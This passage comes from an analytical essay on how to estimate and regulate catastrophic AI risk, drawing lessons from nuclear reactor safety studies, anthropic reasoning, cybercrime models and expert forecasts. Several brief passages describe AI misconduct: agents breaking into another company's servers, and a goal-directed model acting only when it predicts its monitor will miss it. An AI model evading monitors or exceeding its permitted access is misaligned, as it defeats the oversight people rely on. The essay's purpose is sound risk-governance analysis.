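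The same correction applies to an airliner. It took a second 737 MAX crash to expose the error in the FAA's estimate. For a one-shot catastrophe, somebody has to find the error beforehand by checking the argument, which can take a long time. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when a physicist and a philosopher found a gap in its safety case. The gap concerned what survivors can learn from their own survival.

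### What survivors can learn from having survived

The collider's safety case relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that any observer must find that their own species has survived so far. If intelligent life takes more than 4 billion years to evolve, every observer's planet will have survived at least that long, even if catastrophes sterilise most planets quickly.

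Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom generalised the objection in *Anthropic shadow* (2010). They argued that estimates based on historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers, such as very large asteroid impacts. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to discover.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, each with a 0.1% risk of extinction per million years, and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with a 10% risk. After 10 million years, about 990 of the safe planets and 349 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. The survivors on both kinds of planet find no extinction in their records. If they treat that clean record as something they were bound to see, they can't use it to work out which kind of planet they live on.

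The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this reasoning leaves out some of the evidence. Thomas accepts that survivors were bound to find a clean record, but says their survival is itself evidence of low risk. In the example, 990 of the 1,339 surviving planets are safe, so a survivor who thought the two kinds equally common at the start should now be 74% confident of living on a safe one.

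Because it may seem odd to treat oneself as a random survivor, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who faces no risk of extinction and studies the Earth from a distance. The anthropic shadow can't affect her, since she would still be there if everyone on Earth had died. When she sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time, she should conclude that the risk there is probably low. Thomas argues that an inhabitant of the Earth with the same information should agree with her.

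He makes a similar argument about events that might kill everyone but don't always. Suppose that there have been ten enormous volcanic eruptions in 1,000 generations, and that each had a 90% chance of ending human life. The observed rate is 1% per generation. Someone who corrects for the shadow would say that the true rate is about 9%, because most eruptions leave nobody to record them. But at that rate the chance of lasting 1,000 generations would be less than one in 10³⁷, compared with about one in 8,400 at a rate of 1%. The two effects cancel. In general, the probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is

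pᵏ × qᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the chance of an eruption in each generation and q the chance of surviving one. The value of p that makes this largest is k/n, the observed rate, whatever q is.

Toby Crisford had made a simpler version of the point in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), which replaces extinction with a change in the colour of the sky. If catastrophes can change the sky from blue to another colour without killing anyone, people who still see a blue sky will tend to have had fewer catastrophes than average. But they have no reason to adjust their estimate of the risk, because the sky's colour adds no information to their historical record.

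Thomas and Crisford seem to be right about how to use a record. Even Tegmark and Bostrom, who took the anthropic shadow seriously, concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year. They reasoned that if cosmic catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe was likely to have happened, but Earth formed fairly late.

For AI, the dispute matters much less than the length of the record. Even on Thomas's view, a decade without a catastrophe rules out only very high rates, and the years before powerful AI existed are no evidence about its risk. His argument is useful to regulators because it implies that they can count near misses without raising the total to account for histories that nobody survived, though the other difficulties with counting precursors remain.

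### Would anyone be left to learn?

The one-shot argument applies only to catastrophes that destroy the ability to learn, and many people doubt that an AI catastrophe would do so. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism argue in the Breakthrough Journal that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They think the plausible disasters mostly involve people misusing AI in war, crime or terrorism, and that the debate has focused too much on extinction. They compare the incidents of 2026 to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails.

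The comparison with test flights is partly right, because developers did learn from those incidents. But test pilots normally keep their aircraft within a designated range, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The two writers are correct that developers had switched off some of the safeguards used in commercial products. That makes the incidents weaker evidence about ordinary use, but not about the developers' ability to contain what they test.

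In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone by means of nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the researchers found the threat "cannot be ruled out", but that all three routes required human action and anyone attempting them would face major obstacles. RAND's Michael Vermeer said that predictions of extinction depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

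Human involvement may well make extinction less likely, but it wouldn't make extinction easier to learn from. The obstacles to causing extinction are a better reason to think we might get a second chance, because anyone who has to overcome many of them will probably fail visibly at least once before succeeding. How far we could then rely on learning from that failure, rather than on foresight, depends on how many people it kills.

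Casper and his colleagues at the Belfer Center studied AI-assisted terrorist attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds they took from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects such an attack to happen eventually, and part of the study's purpose is to help prevent a second or third, which is how the older sectors think about accidents.

Other specialists expect less dramatic change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI has significantly improved what terrorists can do. Both assessments suggest that investigators will have a series of similar attacks to study. The main obstacle for attacks of this size is that regulators may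 not have long to act. Casper says published models lag about six months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model contributed to an attack, its developer could withdraw it, but regulators might have only six months before someone published an equally capable model that nobody could withdraw.

Governments could investigate a disaster that killed millions of people, but counting such disasters would be an intolerable way to measure the risk. To show that they happen less than once in 1,000 years, governments would need about 3,000 years without one. They would have to estimate the risk from its possible causes instead, and even then they might not act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, describe this failure to act on pandemics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, at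 least 11 high-level panels recommended improvements, most of which governments never made. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 or $2 per person a year. COVID arrived within months, and even afterwards governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Survivors of an AI-enabled pandemic could learn from it, but this history gives little reason to assume that they would.

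According to the Breakthrough Journal, RAND rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads, although a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. Some survivors would know what had happened, but they might no longer have laboratories, regulators or electricity. Nobody knows how many deaths a modern society can suffer before it loses the ability to correct its mistakes.

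Common scales of harm do not show whether anyone would be left to improve the rules after a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths as an example of its "catastrophic" level. A pandemic that kills 2 million people and human extinction both qualify.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed the idea of accumulative risk, where many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer withstand shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of gradual decay is the decline of journalism as chatbots answer questions that used to send readers to news sites. People could observe and reverse each step, so there are many chances to correct course at first, but the result may eventually be as irreversible as a one-shot catastrophe. Unlike a crash, gradual decline has no single date that would prompt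 an investigation, and people get used to it.

After extinction or a permanent loss of control, no one can revise the risk limit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late, but they consider the available forecasts too unreliable to guide governments. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that forecasters normally set a deadline and wait to see whether they were right, which is "not wholly satisfactory" if the prediction is that everyone will die. He sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses as well, because people can observe those and may learn something about the larger ones.

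Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check on any estimate of a very large risk. If a method predicts that an AI-enabled attack killing 50 people will happen once every ten years, and three happen in the first year, there is good reason to distrust its estimate of extinction risk. If its predictions of small disasters are accurate, that estimate deserves somewhat more trust, but only for extinction scenarios with the same causes as the small disasters.

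## Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

Ord and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with small disasters, but somebody first has to make the predictions. In the early 1970s, the US government wanted to know how likely a reactor core was to melt, and no reactor of the standard American types had ever melted down. American nuclear engineers built up the probability from the steps that would have to come before a meltdown. Several groups now want to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes in the same way, so it matters how well the method worked for reactors and what it required.

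### How engineers put a number on a meltdown

Reactor safety had long relied on a conservative, qualitative approach, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Designers listed the accidents a plant had to withstand, built in generous margins and added layers of protection, but none of these steps gave the probability of an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials hoped that low risk estimates would reassure the public, agency historian Thomas Wellock writes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission started a three-year project under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

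Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. An event tree starts with something going wrong and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails.

In an invented example, a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. When the pipe breaks, electric power fails one time in 1,000. The emergency cooling fails one time in 100 with power and cannot run without it. If the core melts, the containment building leaks one time in ten, or one time in two if the equipment that protects it has no power.

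| Power | Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | No meltdown |
| Works | Fails | Holds | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Meltdown |
| Works | Fails | Leaks | 10⁻⁶ | Meltdown and release |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Meltdown |
| Fails | Fails | Leaks | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Meltdown and release |

The last four rows add up to 1.1 meltdowns per 100,000 years. Power failures cause only 9% of the meltdowns but a third of the releases, so an engineer who wants to protect people living nearby should look at the backup generators first.

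The one-in-100 figure for the cooling system comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If the cooling fails when a valve sticks (9 times in 1,000) or when both of its pumps break down (3 times in 100 each), the chance is

0.009 + (0.03 × 0.03) ≈ 0.01

The method can estimate the risk of a meltdown even if no reactor has ever melted down, because engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail.

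In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. American reactors of the types studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years. By the rule for clean records, that experience could exclude only rates above one in 67, which is 300 times the team's estimate. The team also calculated that accidents at 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people roughly once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would.

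### The Lewis review

Critics attacked these figures, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over the regulatory work, appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the panel said that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. It could not tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

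Some of the errors were crude. To estimate how often a shared cause would stop a reactor from shutting down, the team had taken the geometric mean of two bounds a factor of a million apart. Bounds of one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion, for example, would give one in 10 million, which could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The panel called the practice "most deplorable". Although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, the team had used the same shortcut to estimate the chance that one would disable two safety systems together.

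Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. The team gave operators no credit for improvising, though operators had improvised successfully during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The panel had no way to weigh these errors against those that made reactors look too safe. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record could establish.

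Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* did not accept the panel's agnosticism. It argued that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst four times too low. Its best guess was one core melt per 240,000 reactor-years.

The NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and told its staff to use the method with caution. About two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a core melt at any American reactor by then was only about 2%. But the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and both occurred in the accident. Wellock says the accident revived the method, because investigators concluded that regulators should have paid more attention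 to it.

### The safety goals and the record

In 1986 the NRC decided how safe was safe enough. It did not start from meltdown calculations. Its goals say that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and that reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. At the time, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals work out at

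0.0005 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths

0.002 × 0.001 = 2 in a million a year for cancer

Probabilistic risk assessment applies the goals to a particular plant by estimating how often its core would melt, how much radioactivity would escape and who would be exposed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later adopted one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a working benchmark. The NRC uses these numbers as guidance and does not decide from them alone whether a plant may run. It describes its approach as combining probabilities with "qualitative engineering judgment".

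The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Since the study, three accidents have severely damaged cores at nuclear power stations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core every 4,000 reactor-years.

| Estimated or tolerated frequency | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
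|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Rasmussen) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 240,000 (Science Applications) | 0.08 | 0.01% |

The observed rate is three times Rasmussen's figure but within the range his team gave. That is a good result for an estimate made before anyone had seen such an accident. The more optimistic analysts did much worse.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. With only three accidents, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 32,000 and one in 2,300. Rasmussen studied American water-cooled plants, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet graphite reactor whose operators had disabled safety systems for a test. At Fukushima a tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once, the kind of shared cause that the Lewis panel thought the study had handled badly. Downer cites higher rates from analysts who include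 smaller or earlier meltdowns. Rasmussen's errors may also have partly cancelled out, as the panel suspected.

Still, von Hippel's doubt and Rasmussen's estimate are compatible. The method gave a roughly correct answer, but it took half a century and three disasters to confirm this. Nobody could carry out the same check for extinction from AI.

### What has to change for AI

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident. But like Farmer, it knew where a plant's radioactivity was, and it knew that a large release was possible only if the fuel melted. Even a failure nobody had thought of would have to overheat the fuel to cause such a release.

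In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. They held a workshop with 22 experts and reviewed the main proposals. They found no agreement on what the state of the art in risk modeling is, although the European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods.

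One response is to give up precise probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. The assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could enable them. They also write down the assumptions behind every estimate, so a reviewer should be able to follow the reasoning. The Lewis panel had found this very hard to do with Rasmussen's study.

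Ranges reflect the available knowledge more accurately than single numbers, but multiplying them together produces a much wider range. If a path to harm has five steps and the probability of each could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the product lies between one in 10 billion and one in 100,000. A regulator with a limit of one in a million could not tell from this estimate whether the risk exceeds the limit.

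Other researchers want to narrow the ranges with test results. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published much of this work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. Estimating harm from a score requires describing who would use the capability, against whom, and what else would have to go right for the attacker.

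Bayesian networks are one way to connect these pieces. Each node represents an uncertain fact, and arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), published by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using these networks to assess cybercrime risk, with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords) as a case study.

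A small invented network shows how evidence would change an estimate. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives phishers serious help. If it does, a certain company has a 4% chance of a breach this year, and otherwise 2%. The overall chance is

(0.3 × 4%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 2.6%

A test then shows the model writing convincing messages. Suppose that 80% of seriously helpful models would pass this test, and 20% of the others. The chance that this one is seriously helpful rises to

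(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and the chance of a breach rises to about 3.3%. The analyst can repeat the calculation after each new test or incident. It is only as good as the 80% and the 20%, though, and to measure those somebody would need to know how past test results related to real crimes.

### A published model of cybercrime

SaferAI researchers attempted this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues. They built nine models of different kinds of attack, each of which estimates, in effect,

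annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of success by dividing each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The other main inputs were scores on two tests, one made of puzzles from hacking competitions and the other of real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts how much an AI model with a given score would change each quantity, using a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. They also had language models play experts, which is much cheaper but may repeat the same mistake many times, since the simulated experts all come from similar training data.

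Each expert gave a range, so the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from every range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. In the results, AI made attacks faster and more effective and extended them to more targets, although how it helped varied between the nine models.

An invented calculation shows how wide such distributions can be. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and a success costs $2 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. If AI brings in 20 more groups, raises the number of attacks to 15 each and increases the success rate to 7%, the damage becomes

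120 × 15 × 0.07 × $2 million ≈ $250 million

Suppose each of the four quantities is uncertain by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about nine, or from $28 million to $2.3 billion. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts misjudged AI's general usefulness to criminals, the factor is 81 and the range is $3 million to $20 billion. This is why Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates often ignore how one step's probability depends on another's.

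A range this wide could still help a regulator compare attacks or safeguards, because some errors affect both sides of a comparison equally. It would do little to show that one model meets a precise limit.

### From phishing to loss of control

This approach suits parts of cybercrime well. Companies send fake phishing messages to their own staff and count the clicks, insurers keep records of claims, and Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. Many victims never report an attack, but analysts can estimate how many.

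Data on AI-assisted attacks go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe an attacker with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025, while still directing much of the operation himself. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A risk model fitted to the first case would have been badly wrong about the second, less than a year later.

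For biological weapons, a few laboratory trials give some evidence about whether AI helps with particular tasks, but hardly any about how many people would try to use a weapon. For loss of control, almost every step is a matter of judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it were true:

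- 65% that people will be able to build powerful, planning AI systems by 2070
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so
- 40% that it will be much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that people still want to use
- 65% that some will then seek power in damaging ways
- 40% that this will end in humanity's permanent disempowerment
- 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe

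The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Using the same six steps, Nate Soares arrived at more than 77% and David Thorstad at 0.00002%, a difference of a factor of nearly four million. Carlsmith's tree makes it easier to find where two people disagree, but it has no data like the pump and valve records that could help settle who is right.

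Even when a step has data, past frequencies can mislead if the step involves an attacker, because attackers, unlike failing pipes, look for a system's weakest point. Suppose that criminals can enter a company's network by two routes, which work 10% and 9% of the time, and have so far used both equally often. The average success rate is 9.5%. If the company closes the first route, the criminals will use the second every time and succeed 9% of the time. An analyst who treated the attacks like random failures would have expected the number of breaches to fall by about half. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

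An AI system that pursued its own goals would be even harder to model, because it could be both an attacker and the system being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling advanced AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions in a test, the 1% failure rate applies only to actions like those in the test. A model that could tell when the monitor was likely to fail might act only then, and its chance of escaping notice would be far above 1%.

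### What expert forecasts add

Where analysts have no data, they can ask people for an overall probability. The largest survey of AI researchers is still the 2023 one cited in the discussion of Compton's limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people with papers at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction within the next 100 years was 5%, and the mean was about 14% because a minority gave very high figures. About 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

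Being an expert on AI does not make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has therefore compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on questions about politics and economics. After participants in its 2022 tournament had spent months exchanging arguments, the median AI specialist put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

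Further discussion hardly brought the estimates closer together. In a later project, the institute paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups expected powerful AI eventually, but they disagreed about how quickly it would change the world and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

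By mid-2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved for the institute to score them. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

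This record is a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow progress. It doesn't show that the high estimates are correct, because someone can correctly predict how soon an AI will solve olympiad problems and still be wrong about what it will do afterwards. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

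There is no set of 100 comparable extinction risks with which to test whether the specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better kind of estimate. If there were 100 independent events to which the two groups gave those probabilities, the chance that none of them happened would be 68% if the superforecasters were right and 5% if the specialists were right.

Conditional forecasts connect this work to AI risk models. In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. The difference implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most specialists did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Their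 risk forecast could still be correct, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested only novices.

### What would count as a usable estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that governments should keep forecasts of human extinction from AI out of policy. They distinguish three ways to support a probability: counting similar cases, deriving it from a tested theory, or relying on someone's judgement. Astronomers can count craters and calculate orbits to estimate the risk from asteroids. For extinction from AI, they find neither a suitable set of past cases nor a theory, and they think judgement alone is too weak a reason for a government to restrict what people may do. A forecaster who habitually says 1% when the truth is 0.01% could still have an excellent record on ordinary questions, so nobody would notice the error.

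By their standard, a model of phishing losses could qualify if it predicted next year's losses well, while Carlsmith's 5% could not. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they prefer policies that would help whichever forecast is correct, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This is persuasive for cheap measures but gives less guidance on expensive ones, such as delaying a powerful model for a year, because whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose, and its choice will favour some estimates over others.

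Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer to the harm itself. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend using the estimates to choose capability thresholds, which developers then apply from day to day.

For example, suppose a regulator will tolerate an added risk of one in 1,000 a year that someone carries out a particular attack, and analysts expect 20 attempts a year. The model may then raise the chance of success per attempt by no more than

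0.001 ÷ 20 = 1 in 20,000

Experts would estimate the test score at which a model gives that much help, and the developer would need extra safeguards for any model that reached that score. If the experts disagreed by a factor of ten, the regulator could use the most cautious estimate. The estimate only has to be good enough to show that one threshold is more sensible than another. Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

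Researchers at SaferAI would give numerical risk estimates a larger role in decisions. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that every developer state a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per year, and that regulators eventually set it. Risk models would be used to turn this tolerance into measurable conditions for capabilities and safeguards. If an AI model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attempts, or development must pause. Under Touzet and colleagues' scheme, independent experts would audit the developer's risk model before regulators compared its results with the tolerance. An acceptable estimate would cover the complete path from the AI system to the harm, account for dependencies between steps and include its uncertainty.

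For the most severe outcomes, Touzet and colleagues also want guarantees that do not depend on probabilities, as other industries require, though they admit that present AI systems are too opaque to provide them. An explicit tolerance at least gives outsiders a number they can dispute. Campos and colleagues give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack. Few electricity customers would accept that risk if someone described it to them this way.

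Collman, Rogero and Brewer, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest demand for numbers, although they expect the numbers to be alarming. Their *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines the policies of five AI companies, mostly from early 2025. All five policies listed dangers the company could foresee, but none gave the total risk, the chance that a test would miss a dangerous ability, or the amount of remaining risk the company would accept. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate rather than leave the risk out.

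Collman and colleagues would accept a guess if it covered unknown paths as well as known ones, came with an explanation, and could lead someone with the necessary authority to stop the work. They are right that a company which continues is already assuming the risk is tolerable. But no component data supports a guess about unknown paths, and a company under commercial pressure could easily guess low. They expect outside criticism to expose such guesses, but Carlsmith's reviewers could see every step of his reasoning, and their criticism did not bring the estimates closer together.

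The four groups disagree less about crime than about extinction. They could all use a model of phishing losses that kept predicting correctly, and agree to discard one that didn't. A similar test is sometimes possible for claims with a deadline. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Analysts could check some of the steps now, for example by counting devices with unpatched flaws and measuring how fast earlier networks of hijacked computers spread, but they have no data on whether the agents would attempt a takeover.

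For steps like that one, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to map the possible sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything they could not at least bound. Collman and colleagues would object that readers tend to treat a missing number as zero, and the Reactor Safety Study supports their objection. The study left out sabotage for good reasons, but its chart comparing reactors with meteorites showed nuclear risk as a single line that did not include sabotage. An AI developer could avoid this problem by publishing its total for the paths it can estimate alongside a list of the paths it cannot. A regulator could then refuse to treat the total as the whole risk.

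## Which institutional features still work for AI

A regulator who cannot trust an estimate of total risk can still send inspectors, withhold a licence or order a shutdown. Regulators in aviation, radiation protection and water supply all use these kinds of powers alongside numerical risk levels, and reactor regulators relied on them before anyone had calculated the probability of a meltdown.

The risk levels used in aviation, radiation protection and drinking water depend on things that frontier AI mostly lacks: a known accident rate, a physical measurement that corresponds to harm, repeated failures to learn from, and a limit on how much one failure can destroy. An institutional feature that needs none of these should work for AI too. The table applies this test to AI catastrophes that kill millions of people or everyone. Several features in the lower rows would work better for events that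 kill tens of people.

| Feature | Needs a known accident rate? | Needs a physical measurement? | Needs repeated failures? | Needs a bounded loss? | Works for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand by people without a stake | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the operator | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approval before operation | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it comes before internal use |
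| Independent audit | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Defence in depth | No | No | No | Only the outermost layer | Yes |
| Authority to stop | No | No | No | No | Yes, until a model's weights are public |
| Safety margins | No | Some scale | No | No | Mostly |
| Incident reporting and no-blame investigation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Where precursors exist |
| ALARP | No | Some sign that risk fell | No | Yes | In part |
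| Provisional values with scheduled revision | No | Usually | No | Yes | If releases leave time |
| Design stability | No | No | Long service | Yes | If changes are slower or smaller |
| Statistical checks of a numerical limit | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction after the catastrophe | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each state choosing its own level | No | No | No | Within its borders | No |

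### Who sets the limit and who has to prove it

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products meet that standard, and inspectors check at the start and again later. American and French nuclear regulators use numerical limits on core damage. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies more on a safety case, a document in which the operator lists the hazards and argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonable. A regulator can reject a poor safety case even if nobody knows the accident rate.

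It helps to set the limit before anyone has spent money on a project that might exceed it. After physicists had described very different levels of collider risk as reassuring, Kent called for risk bounds to be agreed in advance.

Frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits and judge for themselves whether they have met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the policies often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect what the policies promise, not what staff do, and they use a standard that SaferAI, where the researchers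 worked, helped to develop.

A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance (who decides and who checks), but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The median company scored about the same on both, 20% and 17%. Analysing AI risk is scientifically difficult, but no company needs new science to appoint a chief risk officer or involve internal auditors. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies have therefore neglected many of the practices they could most easily copy from other sectors.

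The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which had declined to give one. If the burden of proof had rested on Anthropic, a regulator could have treated the missing assessment as a reason to delay the release.

Operators can also meet this burden only on paper. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Regulators therefore need staff who can redo parts of the operator's analysis and ask about what it leaves out.

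### Approval has to come before internal use

A nuclear operator needs a licence to build a plant, to run it and to take it apart. An AI developer makes comparable decisions when it starts a large training run, when it lets staff or agents use the new model internally, and when it releases the model. If approval were required only at release, it would come too late to address some of the worst risks.

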